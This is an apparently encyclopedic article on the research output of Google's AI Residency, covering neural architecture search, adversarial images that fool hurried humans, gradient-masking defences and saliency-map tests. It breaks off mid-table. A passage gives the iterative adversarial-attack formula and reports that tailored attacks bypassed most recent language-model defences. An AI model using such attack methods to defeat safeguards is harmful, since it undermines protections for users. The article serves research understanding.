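# Research output of the Google Brain and Google AI Residents

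## The residency and its publication record

The Google Brain Residency was a twelve-month programme in which Google hired people to learn machine-learning research by doing it. Google launched it in October 2015, and the first residents arrived in June 2016 at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group in Mountain View, California. Dean and Phillips (2017) report in *Google Brain Residency Program* that some residents had just finished a bachelor's degree, while others had a doctorate or years in industry, and that their subjects ranged from computer science and physics to biology and neuroscience. Staff researchers mentored them. The programme's stated purpose was to start research careers, and papers were its publicly visible output.

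The first class had 27 members. Two of its graduates, Metz and Liu (2017), welcomed 35 more residents in July 2017 in *The Google Brain Residency Program*. Google then opened the programme to its other research teams and renamed it the Google AI Residency. The new name is common from 2018 on, but Julius Adebayo, then a resident, used it in December 2017 in a profile on Google's student blog (Google, 2017). The 2018 class was the first to work in offices around the world. By November 2019 the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley (2019) in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*. The next intake could stay for up to 18 months.

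Most of the residents' work concerned neural networks. A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Its architecture is the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Training means running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. The test error is the share of examples not used in training that the trained network gets wrong. Much of the residents' work involved changing one part of this process and measuring the effect on the test error.

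Researchers in this field publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. The three most important here are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three also host workshops, which take shorter or less finished work and review it more lightly. The distinction between conference and workshop papers matters a good deal for Google's totals.

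### A resident's year

The fullest first-hand account comes from Colin Raffel, who joined the first class straight from a doctorate on machine learning for music. He said the best description he had heard of the residency was that it was like a year of a PhD spent at Brain instead of a university. He read papers for an hour or two each morning, wrote code for experiments the rest of the day, and reported to several informal advisers. He chose his own problems, mostly in sequence analysis because he knew that area, and never saw researchers pressed to work on something useful to a Google product. Another resident also described this freedom, asking which other machine-learning lab would have let him write a paper on chemistry.

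Universities could also seldom match Brain's hardware. Neural networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), and as a student Raffel had spent considerable time getting more speed out of his only one. At Brain, nobody minded if he ran an experiment on dozens or hundreds. He thought this changed the research itself, because researchers could try many ideas and settings and be "a bit more careless" about getting everything right before starting an experiment. Some of the residents' best-known projects would hardly have been possible without this hardware, especially neural architecture search, in which a program trains large numbers of candidate networks to pick a good one.

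Size also had drawbacks. Raffel had to turn down promising collaborations for the first time in his life, and he found that some fellow residents happened to be building a model very similar to his.

### Counting the papers

A resident paper has at least one author who did the work as a resident. Google's first tally came seven months into the program, when Dean and Phillips reported 21 conference submissions and marked the residents among the authors with asterisks. Their list has 23 entries, but two titles appear twice because the authors presented the work at a workshop and also submitted it to ICLR. Removing the repeats leaves 21. Two more pairs look like the same project under slightly different titles, so the number of separate projects was probably closer to 19. Of the 27 residents in the class, 17 are marked with an asterisk. Raffel had no papers on the list yet.

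Fourteen of the entries were submitted to ICLR 2017. The main conference accepted eight, and three went to the workshop track. The remaining three are not in ICLR's programme but appeared elsewhere that year, two at ICML in the summer and one, under a new title, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

In July 2017 Metz and Liu wrote that the class had published over 30 papers, including 15 at ICLR and 11 at ICML, and had another 18 under review elsewhere. Not all 26 of the ICLR and ICML papers were main-track papers. The residency's publications page, Google Research's *Google Brain Residency*, lists 43 items, including eight main-track and six workshop papers at ICLR, and seven main-track and two workshop papers at ICML.

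Google's conference announcements list most of the missing papers. *Research at Google and ICLR 2017* (Goodfellow, 2017) includes the same eight main-track papers and seven or eight workshop papers, depending on whether one counts REBAR, which also went to an ICML workshop. *Google at ICML 2017* (Google Research, 2017) lists seven papers in the main programme and four at workshops. That makes 15 or 16 for ICLR and 11 for ICML, which is close to Google's totals. The totals therefore include both full papers and workshop papers, in nearly equal numbers for ICLR.

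Some papers also count twice. A robotics paper on learning rewards from video appeared at an ICLR workshop and then at RSS, a robotics conference, and the conversation paper appeared at an ICML workshop before EMNLP. This may be why the venue figures in the July post add up to 36, while the post gives the total only as "over 30". Counting workshop papers isn't improper, but the best figure for resident papers that passed full review at ICLR and ICML in the first year is 15.

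It is harder to tell how much of the work was the residents' own. By custom, the first-named author of a machine-learning paper did most of the work, and a resident comes first in 15 of the 23 entries on the January list. All 23 also have at least one co-author without the asterisk that marks residents. The later list of 43 does not mark residents, but 19 of its items include at least one of three mentors who had no asterisk in January: Quoc Le, Mohammad Norouzi and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. PathNet, a method for reusing parts of a large network across tasks, is an extreme case. It has eight authors, and David Ha, whom Dean and Phillips had marked as a resident, is the fifth.

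The lists measure the combined output of residents, experienced researchers and Google's machines, without showing how much each contributed. Google did not compare the totals with those of any similar group, such as doctoral students of similar background or new staff with the same mentors. Many residents were strong candidates before they arrived (Raffel already had his doctorate), so the number of papers can't show how much of the residents' success came from training and how much from selection.

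### The range of the work

The list of 43 shows what subjects the papers covered better than it shows how good they were. Its most consequential entry outside architecture search is probably *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, on the sparsely-gated mixture-of-experts layer. An ordinary layer uses all its parameters for every input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and another small network, called the gate, that learns to send each input to only a few of them. This allows the total number of parameters to grow enormously with very little extra computation per input. Azalia Mirhoseini, the resident on the paper, was the second of seven authors, after Noam Shazeer. Layers of this general kind later became common in large language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both from 2025.

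*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, by the residents Justin Gilmer and Samuel Schoenholz with three others, is the chemistry paper that pleased Raffel's colleague. It describes a network that represents a molecule as a graph, repeatedly updates a set of numbers for each atom using those of its neighbours, and predicts a property of the whole molecule from the result. Several residents worked on generative models, which produce new images or sounds. Luke Metz and Augustus Odena each led a paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. Cinjon Resnick co-wrote a paper on a system for synthesising musical notes. Akosua Busia worked on predicting the structure of proteins, and Mirhoseini and Hieu Pham worked on a program that learns how to divide a large network's computation among the available processors.

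The clearest safety project was in robotics and came from the second class. A robot that learns by trial and error has to get back to its starting position before each new attempt. If it falls over or wanders somewhere it can't return from, a person has to step in, and on a real machine the mistake may be expensive. *Leave No Trace*, by Benjamin Eysenbach and three co-authors, is an algorithm that keeps the robot away from states it cannot reset from. The demonstration Google pictured used a simulated four-legged robot, so it is evidence about the method more than about physical robots in a laboratory.

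### What Google showed after 2017

The list of 43 ends in 2017, and for later classes Google published selections instead. Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018) features four papers from the second class: *Leave No Trace*, a study of whether doctored images can fool people as well as computers, a way to train networks 10,000 layers deep, and a way to shorten training by using larger batches of examples. It gives no total and does not identify which authors were residents. The copy of the post signed by the programme's manager, Lee (2018), ends by inviting applications for 2019. Dean and Phillips had ended their post with a similar invitation, and Metz and Liu had ended theirs with the date the next round would open. These posts were recruitment notices as well as reports, so they were unlikely to include failed projects.

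A year later Meckley picked five projects from the third class:

- a translation system trained on billions of sentence pairs from more than 100 languages
- a generator of scalable vector graphics, meant to help designers of fonts
- a method for training generative adversarial networks that comes with theoretical guarantees
- a technique for noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data
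- a study of label smoothing, the practice of training a network towards slightly less than full certainty

The fourth of these shows how specific the work could be. A generative model can estimate how probable an image is, and an unfamiliar image should get a low score. In Meckley's example, from a collection of clothing pictures, the background pixels dominate the score. The residents' method takes a ratio that cancels the background's contribution, so the result depends on the garment's pixels.

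Besides papers, Meckley credited residents with founding the organisation Queer in AI and developing the model behind Google's interactive Bach doodle. Meckley again gave no total for residents' output, although the programme was by then more than three times its original size. Readers therefore can't tell from Google's posts whether output per resident rose or fell as the programme grew.

Google's announcements for each ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2017 to 2019 list its accepted papers and their authors, but they highlight all Google staff in blue without distinguishing residents. The ICLR 2017 announcement also uses asterisks, which mark authors who did the work while at Google and could easily mislead a reader coming from the January list. For the paper *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dean and Phillips starred Metz, the resident, while Goodfellow's announcement three months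 later starred only Ben Poole, a co-author.

Google's later conference announcements do not identify residents' work either. Howard (2017), in *Google at NIPS 2017*, does not mention the residency, and for ICML the following summer Howard (2018) mentions it only as the subject of a question session at Google's booth. Dean (2018), in *Google at ICLR 2018*, lists *Leave No Trace* among dozens of other papers without distinguishing it from them. Petrov (2018), in *Google at NeurIPS 2018*, lists the study of doctored images, which Google had presented as resident work two months before, but does not say which of its seven authors had been residents. Google could annotate authors, as Helton (2019) did in *Google at ICLR 2019* by noting beside Ian Goodfellow's name that he had left the company. Neither Helton (2019), in *Google at ICML 2019*, nor Google's (2019) list of more than 120 papers for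 NeurIPS that December has similar notes for residents. For the classes after the first, readers have to check the footnotes of individual papers to identify residents.

### Results that the lists leave out

A list of titles also doesn't show how the work turned out. Raffel's first project, for example, is on the list. He wanted a network that could find the hierarchy in a sequence by itself, such as the paragraphs, sentences and words in a document. His mechanism either kept or dropped each entry, which left a shorter sequence, and repeating the step might yield coarser and coarser units. Standard training can't adjust a yes-or-no choice like this, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the choice the same. Raffel got around this by deriving the probability that each entry would be kept and training on that.

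The mathematics worked, but he got good results only on a toy problem. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, his model had an error rate of about 30% in identifying individual speech sounds, compared with around 17% for the best systems. He wrote up the work anyway as a short ICLR workshop paper, to let people know that such training was possible. That paper is one of Google Research's 43 items and one of the 15 in Google's ICLR total, and Metz and Liu mention the method again among the residents' open-source contributions, but the error rate appears in neither place.

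The failure led Raffel to suspect that the trouble lay in making all the keep-or-drop decisions before producing any output, so he moved the mechanism into a translation-style model that produces its output one piece at a time. Such models normally use attention, looking back over the entire input for every piece of output. This is slow for long inputs, and the model can't start until the input has finished. Raffel's version could only move forward through the input, so its running time grew in proportion to the length of the sequence and it could process speech as it arrived. He tried it in four of Google's existing code bases, and ICML accepted the resulting paper into its main programme.

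The residents with the similar idea had kept the hard choices and estimated the training signal by random sampling, mainly for speech recognition. Raffel tested their model on summarising sentences. It could not beat a simple model without attention, which suggested to him that it was making no real use of its attention. He attributed this partly to adjustments that speech had required but that did not carry over to text.

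## Experiments in automated network design

Neural architecture search, or NAS, dates back to the late 1980s, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022). It drew wide attention only in 2016, when Barret Zoph, a resident in Google's first class, and his mentor Quoc Le used one neural network to design others. A footnote to Zoph's name on their paper credits the work to the residency.

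### A network that designs networks

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) describe a neural network's architecture as a string of choices, which another network, called the controller, produces. For image recognition, the controller designs the network layer by layer. A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image to detect patterns such as edges. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, the number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into it. The controller takes each choice as input for the next, so later choices can in principle depend on earlier ones.

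A program then builds the network that the string describes, called the child network, and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images. Another 5,000 images form a validation set, which the child never trains on. Zoph and Le set the reward to the cube of the child's best accuracy on that set over the last five passes.

The difficulty is getting from this reward to a better controller. Ordinary training can't do it, for the same reason that it couldn't adjust Raffel's keep-or-drop decisions: a filter is 5 pixels high or 7, with nothing in between. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that needs only the reward and the probability the controller gave to each choice:

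$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here θ stands for the controller's parameters, J for its expected reward, m for the number of children in a batch and T for the number of choices in each string. The t-th choice is a_t, and R_k is the reward of the k-th child. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier children's results. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

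Suppose recent children have reached about 90% accuracy, so b is 0.90³, or 0.729. A new child reaches 93%, so its reward R is 0.93³, or 0.804, and R − b is 0.075. Suppose also that the controller, which computes the probabilities of the four filter heights from four scores, had given each height a 25% probability and picked 5. The gradient of log P is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the score of height 5 and −0.25 for each of the others. Multiplying by 0.075 gives +0.056 and −0.019. Adding these to the scores, with a step size of 1 for simplicity, raises the probability of height 5 from 25% to about 26.4%. If the child had reached only 87%, R − b would have been about −0.07 and the probability would have fallen to about 23.7%.

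The real steps were far smaller. Cubing the accuracy gives more weight to differences between good networks. Going from 90% to 93% adds 0.075, while going from 60% to 63% adds only 0.034. The rule is also crude, because every choice in the string gets the same R − b. A useless choice in a successful child network therefore becomes more likely along with the good ones, a weakness that Adam and Lorraine (2019) stress in *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques*. Separating the useless choices from the good ones takes a large number of trials.

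### What the first search found

The experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, took 12,800 trials. A hundred copies of the controller each had eight child networks in training at a time, using 800 GPUs in all.

Accounts differ on how long this took. White and colleagues say two weeks. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives 21 to 28 days. Zoph's follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), gives 28 days on 800 GPUs, though it mislabels the total of 22,400 GPU-days as GPU-hours. Each GPU trained 16 children on average, so these estimates imply 21 to 42 hours per child.

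The best network had 39 layers and a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, and the error fell to 3.65%. The best human design of the time, DenseNet, had reached 3.74% in one version and 3.46% in another, so the result roughly matched human design. Size explains part of the improvement. The extra filters took the network from 7.1 million parameters to 37.4 million, and a DenseNet with 7.0 million had an error of 4.10%, lower than the 4.47% of the searched network at nearly the same size.

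The design process was also only partly automated. For the 39-layer network, Zoph and Le fixed the position of two layers that shrink the image and grouped the other layers in threes to keep the search manageable. After the search, they tuned the training settings of the best network. When they also let the controller set how far each filter moves at a time, the error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%.

The result on text was stronger. Here the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a language model applies at each word while carrying information forward from earlier words. There were about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, and the search could try at most 15,000. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a model using the best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the previous record. That model had 54 million parameters, compared with 24 million for the previous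 record holder, but a version with 25 million still reached 64.0. Dean and Phillips pictured the cell in their January 2017 post. It also beat the usual LSTM cell at predicting text letter by letter, and it slightly improved Google's translation system, even though engineers had tuned that system's settings for LSTMs.

Residents applied the same kind of controller to other design problems. Irwan Bello and Zoph worked with two colleagues on neural optimizer search, in which the string described a rule for updating a network's parameters. In Mirhoseini and Pham's project on device placement, which means dividing computation among processors, the controller received a reward for shorter running times.

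Zoph and colleagues later reduced the computation needed for the image search by looking only for a small module and stacking copies of it. The search took four days on 500 GPUs, and the resulting network, NASNet, had an error rate of 2.40% on CIFAR-10. The same module, in a larger network trained from scratch, matched the best reported accuracy on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

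### Sharing the weights

Both searches trained thousands of networks, recorded one number from each and discarded the trained parameters. Pham and colleagues developed Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), a method that kept the parameters it trained.

ENAS appeared in February 2018, when its two lead authors, Melody Guan and Hieu Pham, were former residents, so by a strict definition it isn't a resident paper. It is better evidence of what residents did after their year than during it. Guan told Metz and Liu in the summer of 2017 that the residency had led her to choose computer science at Stanford over the statistics doctorate she had planned. Pham lists a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and Google Brain that began in 2017. Zoph was the third author.

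ENAS places every possible architecture inside one large graph. The nodes are small computations, and the edges are the routes data can take between them, so choosing an architecture means choosing a subgraph. Each edge has its own parameters. In a simple recurrent cell with four nodes, for example, the controller might connect node 2 to node 1, node 3 to node 2 and node 4 to node 1. Nodes 3 and 4 feed no other node, so the cell's output is their average. Any other cell that connects node 2 to node 1 uses the same parameters for that connection and benefits from their earlier training. The actual search used 12 nodes with four possible functions at each, allowing about 10¹⁵ cells.

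Training alternates between two phases. The first phase keeps the controller fixed and makes one pass through the training data, sampling architectures from the controller and updating the shared parameters that each one uses. The second phase keeps the shared parameters fixed and updates the controller with REINFORCE, usually for 2,000 steps, using rewards from small batches of validation data. After training, the program samples several architectures, scores each on a single validation batch using the shared parameters, and retrains the highest-scoring one from scratch.

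Every search finished in under 16 hours on one GPU. On CIFAR-10 the error was 2.89% with Cutout, a technique that blanks out patches of the training images, and 3.54% without it. NASNet, at a similar size, had 2.65% and 3.41%. On Penn Treebank the first version of the paper reports a perplexity of 55.8, far below the 62.4 of 2016. Pham and colleagues attributed the improvement entirely to the new cell, which is hard to accept because training techniques had also improved. In their own comparison, an ordinary LSTM of the same size already reached 57.3 when trained with the newer methods.

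The abstract claims a 1,000-fold reduction in computation, but the paper's own figures give a much larger one. The 2016 search used 800 GPUs for 21 to 28 days, or 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days. The comparable ENAS search used one GPU for 0.32 days, so the 2016 search took 52,500 to 70,000 times as much GPU time. NASNet used 450 GPUs for three to four days by Pham and colleagues' count, which is 3,000 to 4,000 times the GPU time of the corresponding ENAS search.

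These ratios do not adjust for the difference in hardware and count only one successful run. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) cites another group's rerun of ENAS, which took six GPU-days, including choosing among candidates, to reach 2.91%. That is still thousands of times less GPU time than the 2016 search used.

### Testing the controller

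Weight sharing produced the saving. The trained controller may have added much less, since almost any selection from a well-chosen set of options can be decent. Pham and colleagues checked this by fully training one random cell for text, which had a perplexity of 81.2. One random pair of image modules had an error of 6.77%, against 3.54% for ENAS without Cutout. These tests are weak because ENAS draws several candidates and keeps the best, while the random method got one attempt.

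Li and Talwalkar tested random search more fairly. They drew random architectures from the search space of DARTS, a rival weight-sharing method, because they considered that space comparable to the one ENAS used. They trained each architecture briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated the process. In total, they tried more than 300 architectures for text and more than 700 for images. They also tested a method that kept the shared parameters of ENAS but replaced its controller with random sampling.

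| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, best run | CIFAR-10 error, average | GPU-days (text, images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% | not given | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2.85% | 3.03% | 2, 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.71% | 2.85% | 1.25, 9.7 |

The ENAS perplexity in the table is 56.3 because the published figure changed after the paper's first version. Random search with early stopping matched ENAS but used 4 to 18 times the GPU time reported for ENAS's search, so this result alone doesn't show that the controller was useless. The last row is stronger evidence against the controller, because that search kept weight sharing and removed only the controller. Small differences in the table mean little, though. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the weight-sharing search with different random seeds, the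 perplexity was 56.5 instead of 55.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error.

Li and Talwalkar also could not reproduce the ENAS perplexity of 56.3 using the architecture and code that the ENAS team first released. The same cell reached only 58.6 with the DARTS training code. The ENAS team later released new code and results that it said reproduced the figure, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked them. None of the 12 architecture-search papers they examined from leading conferences came with everything needed for an exact repeat, though six, including ENAS, had released code for both the search and the final evaluation.

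Adam and Lorraine offer one explanation for the controller's poor performance. They drew 100 text cells from a trained ENAS controller and examined its hidden state, the set of numbers in which it should keep track of its choices so far. The hidden state ended up nearly the same whichever cell the controller had produced, so each choice was almost independent of the previous ones, even though the controller's purpose is to combine choices well. The hidden state did hold some information about the cells. The distance between two cells' hidden states had a correlation of −0.315 with the number of functions the cells shared, but only −0.001 with the difference in their performance. Adam and Lorraine then trained the controller to reconstruct architectures it had produced earlier, which raised the correlation with performance differences to 0.163. This partly fixed the controller's memory, but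 they did not show that the controller then found better networks.

The reward is a second possible cause. In *NAS-Bench-1Shot1*, Zela, Siems and Hutter (2020) used an existing database of about 423,000 small image architectures, each trained from scratch, to test whether scores from shared parameters rank architectures in the same order as full training does. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. For four weight-sharing methods other than ENAS, including Li and Talwalkar's, the correlations lay between −0.25 and 0.3. For ENAS, the order was partly right in one of three search spaces and partly reversed in the other two. ENAS uses this kind of score to choose its final architecture, so in those two spaces its last step was worse than picking at random from the controller's candidates.

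This finding also counts against random search with weight sharing, which Zela and colleagues found mostly explored poor architectures too. Its success in Li and Talwalkar's experiments probably owes much to the DARTS search space. White and colleagues note that architectures in that space differ little in accuracy, and that random search does badly in larger and more varied spaces.

The Google researchers also had evidence that their methods beat random search, and it is strongest for the searches that used the most computation. On Penn Treebank, Zoph and Le's controller found better cells than random search did, judged by either the single best cell or the average of the top few. Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with equal computing resources, and the controller's best network was more than one percentage point more accurate after a short training run. They conceded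 that the gap was smaller than in 2016 and called random search "a difficult baseline to beat". In both cases each child network had its own parameters, so the reward was a reliable measure of the architecture. For ENAS, Pham and colleagues also tried leaving the controller untrained and got an error of 8.92%. That figure can't be compared with the 4.23% from the matching ENAS search, because it was measured on the shared network itself, without choosing an architecture and retraining it.

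A controller can probably beat chance when it gets accurate rewards, but in ENAS it seems to have contributed little beyond what weight sharing and a good search space already provided. Researchers have since mostly stopped using reinforcement learning to design networks. White and colleagues cite direct comparisons in which it performed worse than evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter the best architectures found so far, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide what to try next.

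### Language models as designers

In all these searches, people still had to write the list of options, but by 2026 researchers were using language models for this. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes AgentNAS, in which a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments) examines the data, writes complete architectures as code and revises its designs as results come in. After at most 160 trials, AgentNAS divides the best design into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable parts. A conventional evolutionary search then runs up to 160 more trials to look for a better combination. Each candidate trains on a single GPU of a type released in 2018.

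AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from recognising images projected onto a sphere to predicting the outcome of chess games. The language model's own design already beat those results on 10 tasks. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks ten times each, the evolutionary step improved results by a statistically significant amount on three, while the average test error rose slightly on the other three. Weaker language models could produce good first designs but sometimes failed to divide them into usable slots.

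As in earlier work, the search method mattered far less than the choice of options. When Jeong and colleagues replaced evolution with random search inside the slots, each method won on three of the six tasks. On a task made from tiled CIFAR-10 photographs, 160 random trials among the language model's options led to an error of 11.28%, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 random trials in an earlier, hand-built search space.

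## Tests of adversarial examples and of explanations

Architecture search scores a network by its accuracy on ordinary examples. Other residents ran controlled experiments on networks that were already accurate. Some altered the images to see when a network failed, and others altered the network to see whether popular explanations of its decisions changed too.

### How a small change misleads a network

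An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Training calculates how the network's error would change if each parameter changed a little. To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels, which shows which way to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely.

The change to each pixel can be tiny because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a network's score for "dog" were a plain sum of 100,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every pixel by one brightness step in the direction that raises the score would add 100. Changing them in random directions would typically move the score by only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the image they behave enough like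 sums for the attack to work.

A common form of the attack repeats small steps:

$$X_n=\mathrm{clip}\big(X_{n-1}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_{n-1},y)),\;X-\varepsilon,\;X+\varepsilon\big)$$

Here X is the original image, X_n the image after n steps, and y the wrong class the attacker wants. J is low when the network gives y a high probability, and α is the step size. Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value.

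This calculation requires the network's parameters, but the resulting images often transfer, meaning they also fool networks the attacker has never seen. They transfer better if the attacker designs them to fool several networks at once. It was still unclear whether they could also fool people.

### Images that fool people in a hurry

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested on 38 volunteers whether adversarial examples also fool people who have little time to look at them. The study was one of Google's 2018 highlights. According to a footnote, Gamaleldin Elsayed worked on it as part of the residency, and none of the other six authors has such a footnote.

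Elsayed and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs of cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbage so that networks would assign each one to the other class in its pair. They attacked the combined prediction of ten networks and kept only the images that all ten misclassified. To bring the networks closer to human vision, they added a layer that blurred the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. Two other networks, not used to make the images, misclassified 57% to 89% of them, depending on the classes.

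Each volunteer sat 61 cm from a screen and saw a picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, and the volunteer pressed one of two buttons to name the class. At this speed people make mistakes even on untouched photographs, so a small extra effect is easier to detect. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked. There were four kinds of picture:

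- an untouched photograph
- an altered photograph, such as a cat that the networks took for a dog
- the same photograph with the alteration turned upside down before being added
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards one of the two classes on offer

The main control adds the same disturbance upside down. The flipped disturbance alters the picture just as much but no longer lines up with its contents. It changed the two test networks' answers at most 1.5% of the time.

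People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on this control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which re-reports the experiment, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. In each picture category, most but not all volunteers were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the control: 22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

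The aeroplane trials are better evidence that the alterations steered people's choices rather than just making the pictures harder to recognise, because both available answers were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues found that volunteers picked the class the alteration was designed to suggest significantly more than half the time in all three image groups. The bias was strongest for spiders and snakes.

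These results do not show that the altered images fool people who have time to look. The alterations were large, with an ε of 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and visible on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues chose a size that would still let an unhurried viewer name the right class. In slides from September 2018, they wrote that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Their example was a spider that four of six people called a snake after a brief look, while none of 13 did with more time. The example is striking, but it involves only one image and very few people.

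Veerabadran and colleagues later ran a larger check with 50 people recruited online. With unlimited time, the error rate on cats and dogs was 13.5% for altered pictures and 8.9% for controls. The effect therefore did not disappear completely, but the researchers saw a mundane explanation for some of it. The alterations may have covered details that people needed, while upside-down versions of the alterations would not have.

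Elsayed was the last of the 11 authors on this follow-up, years after his residency. In its main experiments, people saw two versions of the same picture side by side, without a time limit. They might be asked, for example, which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. With an ε of only 2, people chose the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials in one experiment, against 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the images chose it on 85%. People's bias was real but very slight, and they still made few errors when asked to name what an altered picture showed. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that the blurring layer was important, but in the follow-up Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from it.

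Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) were more sceptical of such comparisons in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. In their experiments, agreement between people and networks dropped to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and possible answers. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. They examined related studies that used other kinds of adversarial image, so their findings don't refute Elsayed's result. But the aeroplane trials also forced people to choose between two wrong answers, and similar guesses could explain part of the bias there.

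### A defence that hid the gradient

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman and colleagues (2018) tried to make networks resist adversarial images by changing how the networks receive their input. Colin Raffel, a resident in the first class, was one of the paper's four authors, although his twelve-month residency had ended by the time it appeared at ICLR.

Normally each pixel enters the network as a number. Thermometer encoding turns that number into a row of zeros and ones, and the point where the zeros change to ones marks the level, like the top of the mercury in a thermometer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example with ten levels, in which a brightness of 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls in the eighth level and becomes 0000000111. A brightness of 0.75 produces the same code, so the difference between them is lost.

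Rounding can't stop every attack, because a pixel at 0.79 needs only a small change to reach the next level. Buckman and colleagues also wanted to break up the sum-like behaviour that lets many small changes add together. They combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples made against it. Under the strongest attack then known for an attacker with full access to the network, they reported that accuracy rose from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

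New attacks eliminated the CIFAR-10 gain before the conference. In February 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR had accepted that year and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker. They broke six completely and one partially. A thermometer code stays fixed within a level and jumps at the boundary, so it has no useful gradient. This stops attacks that need a gradient but doesn't remove the network's weaknesses. An attacker can still find them by replacing the code with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.

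Against the new attack, thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 50% accuracy. Without adversarial training, a network with thermometer encoding did no better than an ordinary one.

Athalye and colleagues also pointed out a warning sign in Buckman's results. Adversarial examples made against a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access had left it at about 80%. An attacker with full access can also use the examples made against the other network, so the full-access attack should have been at least as effective. The gap meant that it was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

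Researchers now expect a new defence to be tested against attacks designed for it and checked for signs like this one. The same weakness still appears in defences for language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that tailored attacks had bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Randomising a network to test its explanations

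The gradient an attacker uses can also serve as an explanation. It measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class. Colouring the pixels by this measure gives a saliency map, which is meant to show which parts of the input drove the decision. By 2018 there were many refinements of this method, and people often judged them by whether the maps looked sensible.

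*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging saliency maps by eye alone can be misleading. A footnote credits work on the paper to the residency. In a resident profile on Google's student blog, Julius Adebayo had said he was assessing explanation methods and had come to deep learning "as a skeptic".

The first test replaces a network's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and redraws the map after each step. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Everything a network has learned is in its parameters, so if the map looks the same after they have all been replaced, it must have come from the picture and the architecture alone and can't explain anything the network learned.

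The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that stayed the same afterwards could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

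| Method | How it makes the map | Result |
|---|---|---|
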